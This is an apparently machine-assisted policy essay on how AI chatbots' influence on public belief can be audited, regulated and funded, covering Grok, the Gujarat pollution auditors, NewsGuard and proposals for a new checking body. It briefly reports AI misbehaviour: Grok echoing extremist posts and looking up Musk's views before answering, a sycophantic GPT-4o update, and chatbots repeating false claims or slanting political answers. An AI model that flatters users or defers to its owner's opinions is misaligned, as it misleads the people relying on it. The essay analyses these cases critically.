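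Four days later, xAI instead blamed an update to code outside the language model. It said the update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, including one about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, and that these had led Grok to echo extremist posts. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one widely shared exchange Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself. Outsiders could not settle the question because they had neither the code nor a record of the instructions Grok received with each post.

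Users noticed that Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and published what Grok displayed, a search for Musk's posts on the subject. He found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to do this, and thought xAI might not have intended it. On 15 July, xAI confirmed the behaviour and changed the prompt to tell Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. xAI acted less than a week after users noticed the problem because Grok displayed its searches and anyone could repeat the question.

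The published prompts also allowed the New York Times to test versions of Grok with different instructions in September 2025, using 41 political questions written by the research organisation NORC. It found that the changes up to 11 July had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. This probably did not embarrass xAI much, since Musk had publicly complained that Grok repeated the mainstream media and had promised to change that. Publicity works best against faults that a company doesn't want, and exposing a slant that the owner wants mainly helps users decide whether to leave.

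### What insiders can add

A system prompt does not show how a company trained its model, and reporters have mostly had to learn that from employees. In February 2025, Business Insider used internal documents and interviews with xAI workers to describe how the company taught the people who grade Grok's answers to look out for "woke ideology". That November, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that the sycophantic GPT-4o update had done well in testing partly because users were more likely to come back to it. In its own account, OpenAI had said only that test users seemed to like the update.

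Insiders can explain a company's motives, which audits of a system's outputs can't reveal. But readers can rarely check what an anonymous source says, and the source may have a grudge. Employees who speak out also risk their jobs. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects staff who report catastrophic dangers, but it would probably not protect an engineer who leaked an instruction to favour the tax cap.

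### Companies that auditors named and companies they did not

The best evidence that public audits change products comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classifies photographed faces as male or female. They named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii, which makes Face++. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested all three companies in August 2018, along with two that the first audit had left out.

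| Company | In the original audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The auditors sent the three companies the audit results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press named the companies. The paper they sent did not include company names. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies took a little over six months. Because the audit covered several competitors, each knew that the others might improve first.

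The comparison is suggestive, but it was not a controlled experiment. Nobody measured Kairos or Amazon in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point. The sample was only five companies, and the auditors had chosen the original three partly for their prominence. The gains may also have been narrow, because *Gender Shades* described its set of photographs well enough for a company to rebuild it. IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. When the US government later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, matching two photographs of the same person, it still found large racial differences.

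No published study seems to have compared chatbots to see whether naming their developers in test results leads to improvements. NewsGuard's repeated tests of whether chatbots repeat false claims come closest. For the first year, NewsGuard published only combined results, so no company's own score was public, and the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims nearly doubled. That fits the idea that naming companies matters, though part of the rise came from chatbots refusing fewer questions.

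Auditors could test the effect of publicity without leaving any company out. They would measure a chatbot's errors on 40 topics, publish the results for 20 chosen by lot, and test all 40 again six months later. Suppose errors fell from 30% to 10% on the published topics and from 30% to 25% on the rest. The estimated effect of publication would be:

(30 − 10) − (30 − 25) = 15 points

Such a gap would also suggest that the company had mostly fixed the errors people could see. A general repair would have improved both halves, making the estimate too low. The auditors should leave out topics such as voting deadlines, where not reporting an error could keep someone from voting.

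Political slant will be harder to correct than errors in face analysis. Every photograph in *Gender Shades* had a label that the companies accepted, so they could only argue about details. A developer accused of favouring the tax cap can argue, sometimes correctly, that the auditors used the wrong standard.

### What a public buyer can demand

A government department that buys AI can refuse to pay for a product that fails its conditions. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by White House budget director Russell Vought, sets out how agencies must apply the order. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends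 it.

Under the memo, agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable-use rules, model documentation, user guidance, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, the results of political-bias tests, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government, but they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where possible. New contracts must make the relevant conditions material to payment, so that an agency can end them if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. National security systems are exempt. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows that the rules had reached individual departments by May 2026.

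Outside checkers have been asking for much of this information for years. But vendors give it to the agency, and the memo doesn't require the agency to publish it. A voter who uses a chatbot to read about the tax cap would learn nothing about that chatbot from these disclosures.

The main objection is that these conditions let a government define neutrality. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order includes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it is meant to exclude. It also lists systemic racism and unconscious bias as examples of objectionable concepts, although researchers study both with evidence. An official who applied that list could see an accurate answer about the death penalty as ideological because it mentioned racial disparities in sentencing.

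In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, released a draft contract clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The only "ideological dogmas" it named were diversity, equity and inclusion. Vought's memo allows a developer to build in a partisan judgement if the user asked for it or can easily see it, but the draft left that exception out. The draft would also have let the government test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, without having to disclose them. Secret questions are useful to an independent auditor, but a government that can cancel the contract could use them to punish any answer that officials dislike.

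Companies objected, and GSA revised the clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version keeps the two principles but drops the reference to diversity. A vendor would have to pay for removing its system only if it failed to fix the problem after written notice, and officials would have to give the vendor enough information to understand their decision.

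Defenders of the order can point out that every buyer needs some standard, and that no agency should have to buy a tool that lectures its staff. This argument holds as long as the conditions affect only the version the government uses. But a developer might find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model, and the administration's idea of neutrality would then reach people who never deal with a federal agency. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

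Public buyers could get most of the benefit with less risk if they asked vendors for information instead of a verdict on whether a system is neutral. A state university could require vendors to publish their results on several measures of slant, record when they change a system prompt, and allow independent re-tests. Buyers with different politics could all sign such a contract without having to decide which answer about the tax cap is neutral.

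### What the laws cover

Recent AI laws are mostly about catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, and address influence on belief only marginally. The European Union goes furthest in addressing it. A code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025 under the EU's AI Act, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four specified risks from their most powerful models. One is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition covers only manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

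Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, have independent experts evaluate their models, and require them to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code's definition would cover a model that could run a covert campaign to swing a referendum, but probably not a chatbot that leans 60% one way on taxes because of the websites it finds, since the word "strategic" in the definition implies a purpose.

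The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to ordinary influence. Companies that run the largest services, including ChatGPT's search function from January 2027, must assess and reduce foreseeable negative effects on civic debate and elections, whether or not anyone intended them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and can be fined up to 6% of turnover. But "negative effects on civic debate" could mean almost anything, which gives officials a lot of discretion.

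California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for recognising "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. An early draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), addressed influence on belief by requiring applicants to explain how they would deal with "malign persuasion". It also gave developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. The enacted law contains neither provision. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, still lists misinformation and election tampering among the dangers of AI.

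The final law names no particular risk. The agency could therefore recognise a group that measures political slant, but no developer would have to hire it. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit without treating it as conclusive.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit in California. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must describe any gaps in its evidence or access, but it gives the report to the company, and this law does not require the company to publish it.

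One advantage of the narrow definition is that the teachers' union could go on testing a chatbot's answers without registering, because it would not be examining internal controls. Under a wider definition, critics might have needed the state's permission to criticise an AI company.

New York has concentrated on enforcement. Its attorney general, Letitia James, set up an AI unit in November 2026, mainly to enforce the state's RAISE Act. That law targets severe harms from the most advanced models, but the unit will also provide technical expertise for other investigations. It could conceivably help with a consumer-protection case about false voting information, though nobody has announced one.

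President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor would examine political influence only if the company agreed.

### When correction becomes censorship

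In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might deceive consumers. Microsoft got a letter even though its Copilot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. The same week, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. Neither case depended on a law written for AI.

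Chatbots may be easier to censor than newspapers. An official who wanted a hundred newspapers to drop a story would have to press a hundred editors, and some would report the demand on their front pages. A chatbot's developer can alter millions of private answers by changing one line in a system prompt, and readers won't see that anything is missing. The developer may have little reason to refuse an official's demand to change an answer about a county tax, especially if it sells to the government.

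The risk depends largely on whether officials get to decide what an answer should contain, which they don't if the law only requires disclosure. A company can publish its system prompts, the dates of its changes and its test results without changing what its system says about the tax cap. US courts can still block disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought this forced them to take positions on controversial questions. A plain record of what changed and when should be easier to defend in court.

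A law requiring developers to repeat a test after a serious finding and publish the result would carry somewhat more risk. Companies will train their models to do well on the test, so whoever chooses what it measures has some power over the models' answers. Legislators can limit that power by requiring several measures and setting no pass mark. If a chatbot scored well on giving each side equal space but badly on reflecting expert consensus, its developer would then have to publish both results.

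A mandatory right of reply suits chatbots badly. Florida once required newspapers that criticised a candidate to print the candidate's response. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), partly because editors might avoid controversy. A developer could do the same by having its chatbot refuse questions about the tax cap. Someone would also have to decide which groups deserve a reply, and those groups could hardly respond to private answers they never see. A voluntary version would be more practical. The school district could send the developer evidence that a claim was false, and the developer would publish its decision.

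Orders to change the content of answers are the most dangerous remedy. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's replacement of Wikipedia's text on Taiwan illustrates the result. A narrow order may be justified where an official record settles the matter, as it can for a registration deadline but not for whether the tax cap is a good idea. The order should identify the false statement, let the company choose how to correct it, and be public and open to appeal.

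Some critics think that even limited rules would violate freedom of speech. They argue that a developer's choices about how to cover abortion or taxes are editorial, like a newspaper's, and that users have a right to receive the answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the way platforms select and arrange other people's posts as expression. Whether chatbot output counts as speech is less clear. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that it did.

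Supporters of regulation reply that a handful of companies can also narrow what people read, and that users can't object to a slant they don't notice. This is a good reason to reveal the slant, but a much weaker reason to let officials correct it, because users can leave a company but not a government. Unions and newspapers need no special powers to publish an audit, and their criticism is also speech, so free-speech principles protect them at least as firmly as they protect the developer.

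Informal pressure from officials may be a greater danger than formal rules. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But people who suspect such pressure have to prove it. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lost the same year because they could not show a strong enough link between what officials had said and what the platforms did to them. A voter whose chatbot had quietly stopped presenting the case against the tax cap would find such a link even harder to show.

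Developers could publish every government request to change what their systems say, with a short delay where a criminal investigation requires it. Monitors that keep a chatbot's old answers could then check, for example, whether its answers about a tax cap changed after a governor's office contacted the developer. Google and other companies already publish figures on official requests to remove content.

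## How can the checkers be paid for and kept independent?

Audits, archives and lawyers cost money, and whoever pays for them may want a say in the results. The problem is clearest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, because the auditor has a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again the next year. An experiment at factories in western India studied this conflict of interest.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

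Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private firm that measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the sample, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

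The experiment covered 473 factories for two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random
- they paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000

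Under the old system, auditors reported that nearly 85% of readings were within the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 56% were. The reforms cut that gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not due to better auditors volunteering for it.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which ran the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

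The four reforms were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

### What carries over to AI

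A developer can choose its auditor only when the auditor needs internal access, for example to training records or the log of system prompt changes. For these audits, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool makes as much sense as it did in Gujarat. A union that tests the public chatbot doesn't need the developer's permission, so its independence depends on its own funders.

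The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the pool themselves, so their experiment did not test a levy on the factories. AI developers could pay a levy, but they would lobby over its size. There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. If there were six developers and three auditors, the same people would keep meeting, and a developer could reward a friendly auditor with consulting work. American law already restricts the other services that accounting firms can sell to the companies they audit, and AI auditors would need a similar rule.

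The biggest difference is that no instrument can measure slant, whereas two competent people who sample the same pipe should get nearly the same number. Suppose an auditor reports that 10% of a chatbot's answers about the property tax cap are slanted, and a second team regrades a random sample of 200 and finds that 30% are. The auditor may have been lenient, or the two teams may have read the grading rules differently.

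Re-checks can still help if they cover several companies. If the auditor scores every chatbot 20 points lower than the second team does, the two teams probably disagree about the rules. If the gap is 20 points for the auditor's client but 2 points for the client's rivals, the auditor is probably favouring the client. Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy. It would work for voting deadlines, which have a right answer, but for slant it would pay auditors to guess what the second team will think.

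### Four ways to build a checker

| Model | Who appoints its leaders or auditors | Who pays | Access it can expect | What could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited private auditor | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The developer, or an insurer or large customer | Internal records, under contract | Hope of repeat business, and of jobs at the developer |
| University consortium | Member universities | Foundations, research councils, the universities | Public products and APIs, plus vetted data in the EU | Free credits from developers, and government grants that can stop |
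| Public institute | Ministers or parliament | Taxpayers | Early access by agreement, or records where a law requires it | Whoever sets its remit and budget |
| Newsroom or charity | Its owner or board | Readers, donors, foundations | Public products, donated data, leaks | Funders' changing interests, business deals, the cost of lawsuits |

Private auditing has the most organised supporters. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that companies should not check their own work, whether AI proves to be a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. AVERI works on standards and does not conduct audits, which it expects accounting firms, testing firms or start-ups to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the paper published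 at its launch, concerns safety and security practices, so a slanted answer about taxes falls outside its main focus.

Even so, AVERI's idea of auditing the organisation instead of the individual model (*Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) would suit audits of epistemic power. An auditor who did that at xAI in early 2025 could have asked who could change Grok's system prompt without review, which no test of Grok's answers would have revealed.

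Such auditors are expensive. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The $13 million works out at about $464,000 per person per year. AVERI's funders include current and former employees of AI companies, though no executives, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that wants audits to check compliance with the standards it writes. Kahn adds that the few people with the right skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. Brundage hopes to get round this by building teams of people from accountancy, cybersecurity, non-profits and universities.

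Accreditation alone would not remove the conflict of interest, since Gujarat's auditors were accredited and still had one. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. If a state recognises AI auditors, as California now plans to, it should also consider who assigns them.

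A university consortium would be better suited to keeping a public archive of chatbots' answers. Metaxa and Engler want foundations and universities to share the infrastructure for longitudinal monitoring, and a future US administration to fund it through the National Science Foundation. They also want universities to defend researchers whom companies threaten with legal action. Academics can publish without a client's approval, and a shared archive saves each team from paying to ask the same questions. But academics are slower than journalists, and a consortium with twenty members may take a long time to agree on a codebook.

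Funding can also influence academic research. Credits from OpenAI and Google covered about a quarter of the cost of the 2024 election study by Cen and colleagues. There is no sign that this affected the findings, but a company can stop offering credits to a team it dislikes. In April 2025, the NSF began cancelling grants for research on misinformation, saying the research could be used to infringe on free speech. In 2024, Stanford University cut back its Internet Observatory, which studied election rumours, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. Stanford denied giving in to pressure and said the observatory's founding grants were running out.

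Governments can provide steadier funding and persuade developers to give checkers access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, and its researchers helped run the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But it belongs to a government department, so ministers decide what it works on. When they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

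Britain's National Audit Office has more protection. Its head serves a single ten-year term, a minister cannot dismiss him, and a parliamentary commission examines the office's budget. An AI institute with the same status would be independent of ministers, though a hostile parliamentary majority could still deprive it of funds.

Charities can choose their own targets. AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, which rely largely on grants, were testing Microsoft's chatbot on European elections in 2023, well before most public bodies took an interest. AI Forensics has also released its software for generating questions, and has worked with the Dutch broadcaster NOS. Its weak point is that people who know the subject have to grade many of the answers by hand.

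Small charities cannot easily afford a legal fight. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch closed a project in which volunteers shared data from their Instagram feeds, and said Facebook had threatened it with "more formal engagement". Facebook denied threatening to sue. AlgorithmWatch decided it could not risk going to court against so large a company.

Some newsrooms do business with AI companies. The Washington Post has a content deal with OpenAI, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. OpenAI nevertheless got the worst result in the Post's slant test. NewsGuard, which audits chatbots, sells its ratings of news sites to AI developers, so the companies it tests may also be its customers. When a checker gives a customer or partner a good result, readers need to know about the relationship to judge that result.

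Failing to disclose industry funding can do lasting damage. Epoch AI's *Support us* explains that the research group gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with companies such as Google and with government agencies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced its results in December 2024. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

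### When governments go after the watchdogs

In December 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of leading efforts to make American platforms censor American views. The European Commission condemned the bans. Ahmed, who is British but a permanent US resident, sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

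The American complaint has some basis in Breton's case. In August 2024, before Elon Musk's interview with Donald Trump on X, Breton wrote to remind Musk of the EU's rules on harmful content, and the Commission distanced itself from the letter. A commissioner who writes to a company his institution can fine is using state power. The other four had no such power and did what campaigners do on every subject, which is to publish criticism and urge companies and lawmakers to act on it. An American academic who audits chatbots with them may now have to meet them in Europe.

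NewsGuard's dispute with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, shows how a government can also put pressure on a checker through its customers. WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) explains that much of NewsGuard's business comes from AI companies and from firms that advise advertisers on where to place adverts. NewsGuard rated the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to Trump, 20 out of 100. Newsmax says NewsGuard exists to deprive conservative media of advertising.

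In May 2025, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records going back to its founding in 2018. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that similar demands went to 17 organisations in all. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC wanted journalistic materials as well as business records. The FTC also approved the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard.

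NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in February 2026, claiming that the agency had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches (Abufarha, *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) argued that the FTC had designed the demand to "burden and bleed" it. The FTC called the accusations "untethered from both law and fact".

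The FTC's own case is about competition. In a statement on its settlement with the advertising agency Havas, the FTC alleges that large agencies colluded in a way that cut off advertising money from disfavoured political viewpoints. If rival agencies agreed on which sites to boycott, they may have broken the law whatever ratings they used. NewsGuard's co-chief executive Gordon Crovitz told MediaPost that the company did not work with the three agencies that settled in April 2026.

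NewsGuard does not consistently score liberal outlets above conservative ones. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* lists Fox News at 69.5, above the liberal channel MS NOW at 49.5, and the conservative National Review at 92.5, above CNN at 80. These few scores can't rule out bias. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which thinks most rating firms lean left, still concluded that the Constitution protects NewsGuard's right to publish.

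The FTC withdrew its demand on 17 April. By then, NewsGuard had handed over more than 40,000 pages, according to *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The FTC said its settlement with the agencies had made the investigation unnecessary (Washington Times, 2026). The lawsuit continued, partly because the Omnicom condition remained. On 6 October, appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm that the investigation and the merger settlement had done, according to *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (Perlman, 2026).

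Media Matters, the liberal watchdog, has done better in court. In August 2025, a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for the group's records and found that the agency had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus". Media Matters president Angelo Carusone writes in *Fight, Don't Fold* that the FTC later agreed never to issue a similar demand. These victories show that American courts can protect a watchdog, but a charity with four employees might still have to stop work just to collect the documents.

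### Does AI weaken its own checkers?

The checkers may also face a slower threat from AI itself. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey call current AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions. They argue that universities, the free press and the rule of law depend on expertise, open decisions and people working together, and that AI systems erode expertise, bypass open decision-making and isolate people.

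The evidence of harm is clearest for news organisations. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of the searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. Some of this gap may arise because simple questions are more likely to get a summary and less likely to need a click. But figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, published by the Reuters Institute in January 2026, also show a decline, with Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites down by a third in a year. Google disputes such accounts and said in 2025 that the total number of clicks it sent to websites was fairly stable.

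If a local paper gets 30% of its visits from Google and loses a third of those, it loses 10% of all its visits. It could then lose the reporter who would have compared the chatbot's answer on the tax cap with the county's estimate. The United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005, most of them before ChatGPT appeared, so AI did not start the decline.

There is also some evidence that experts can lose skill when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study was not randomised, and judging political answers is a different skill. But an auditor who lets software grade every answer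 might also get worse at noticing when the software is wrong.

Campaign groups increasingly rely on the tools they monitor. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026), the South Korean digital-rights campaigner Yeo-kyeong Chang describes women's organisations that fear AI deepfakes but are also exploring AI tools to improve counselling for survivors of violence. She opposes both adopting AI uncritically and refusing it outright. Chang also says Korean academic databases hold far more studies on how data protection hinders business than on citizens' rights, though she gives no figures.

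Activists mostly decide for themselves when to use chatbots at work, and almost no organisation has a policy, according to a Korean guide to generative AI for activists quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea civil society group releases first generative AI guidelines for activists* (2026). The guide warns that an invented fact in an official document could ruin a group's credibility. An auditor who pasted unpublished findings into a chatbot would also be sending them to a company that the auditor might be criticising.

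But AI has also made large audits affordable. People would need about ten years to grade the 1.2 million answers in the monitoring plan described earlier, and most of the audits of the 2026 midterms come from groups that could never have hired enough human graders. Hartzog and Silbey are right that institutions can lose readers, skills and independence to AI, but the evidence does not support their claim that this is likely to destroy them. A checker can guard against some of the damage with ordinary rules, such as grading part of every sample by hand and keeping drafts on its own computers.

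### A minimum design for a new body

A new checker should probably start as a charity linked to several universities, because this requires neither a new law nor a developer's consent. Its charter should limit it to measuring what AI systems tell the public and how that affects what people believe. Its board would have nine members, each serving a single six-year term. The universities would choose three, journalists' associations three, and the other three would come from civic groups with opposing politics, such as a taxpayers' association and a teachers' union. The board would approve topics and standards in advance but could not block the publication of any result. No board member could work for an AI developer or own shares in one.

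Asking the questions is the cheap part. A modest yearly budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Eight staff at $180,000 each, including overheads | $1,440,000 |
| Model queries, human graders and questions on a shared survey panel | $160,000 |
| Outside re-checks of a fifth of the grading | $100,000 |
| Payment into a legal reserve | $300,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 |

The eight staff would be a director, two engineers, a statistician, a survey researcher, two editors and a lawyer. At AVERI's planned spending per person, they would cost $3.7 million, so the smaller budget depends on their accepting university salaries. Anyone who began talking to a developer about a job would have to say so and stop working on that company's systems.

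Foundations could supply 45% of the money, public research funders in at least two countries 30%, and universities, newsrooms and unions that want training and technical support 25%. No single funder should give more than 15%, so that losing one would cost at most $300,000, the amount that goes into the reserve each year. The last 25% is the least certain, because it would take fifty organisations paying $10,000 each. The foundations' share is also at risk, because they might all lose interest at the same time.

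Developers should pay nothing towards tests of their public products. If the body later audits a company from the inside, the fee should come from a pool and be capped. For example, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its yearly revenue in *We are committed to transparency*.

Publication rules matter as much as funding. The body would register each study before starting it and publish the results within 90 days of finishing, even when it clears a company or finds nothing. It would correct false voting information within days. It would refuse any access agreement that let a company block publication, and disclose every attempt by a funder, developer or official to change a finding.

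In its first year, it could take on five tasks:

1. Publish its topics, yardsticks and codebook in the first three months, and recruit graders from both sides of the main disputes. AI Forensics' software for generating questions would save some programming.
2. From the fourth month, put the same questions to three chatbots every week, along with a control model that never changes, and store copies of the answers in two countries.
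3. After six months, have a group with different politics regrade a random fifth of the answers, and publish the disagreements.
4. Investigate one local issue with a newsroom that covers it, so that reporters can check the chatbots' claims against county records.
5. Add questions to a shared survey panel to learn whether people who ask chatbots about that issue change their minds.

It should not seek access to developers' internal records in that first year. Negotiating access would take months of the lawyer's time, and it would have little to bargain with before it had published anything.

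## Why should the public trust the checkers?

Suppose the new body reports that a popular chatbot slants its answers about the property tax cap. The voter could not judge the chatbot because she knew too little about taxes and saw only the answers it gave her. To judge the report, she would also need to know about sampling and grading. If she believes the report without being able to judge it, she is trusting the new body instead of the chatbot. Having another institution check the new body would raise the same problem, because she would then have to trust that institution. Each added checker would move epistemic power to another institution without giving any to her.

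Some critics also call such checking undemocratic because it gives a few graders more say than other citizens over what counts as a fair answer. The Norwegian scholars Holst and Molander observe that citizens seem to accept a large role for experts in policymaking. But they may accept it only because they see no practical alternative.

### What a layperson can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that people can sometimes choose sensibly between rival experts without becoming experts themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use:

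- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified judges think of them, including the institutions that gave them their degrees
- whether they have interests or biases that could distort their views
- how often they have been right before

Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policymakers ask much the same questions.

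Agreement is useful only if the experts are at least partly independent. Say each of two auditors reports a slant 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. A voter who starts out thinking a slant is as likely as not should be 80% confident after one report. How much the other auditor's agreement should add depends on this ratio:

P(second reports slant | first did, and slant exists) / P(second reports slant | first did, and no slant exists)

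If the auditors work independently, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and her confidence rises to 94%. If the second always copies the first, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that even a second auditor that follows the first only 40% of the time adds nothing if it does so equally often whether the first is right or wrong. Two teams with the same funder, grading software and politics could come close to a ratio of 1 without speaking to each other.

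A track record helps when laypeople can eventually see who was right. Goldman's example is an eclipse, which only astronomers can predict but anyone can watch. If an auditor says a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, the county clerk can settle the matter within a day. But no later event will show what a balanced answer about the tax cap would have been. An auditor's success with deadlines is therefore a sign of care, but only weak evidence of political fairness.

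Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have tested more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that money distorted the results, but it is a good reason to ask who funded a report.

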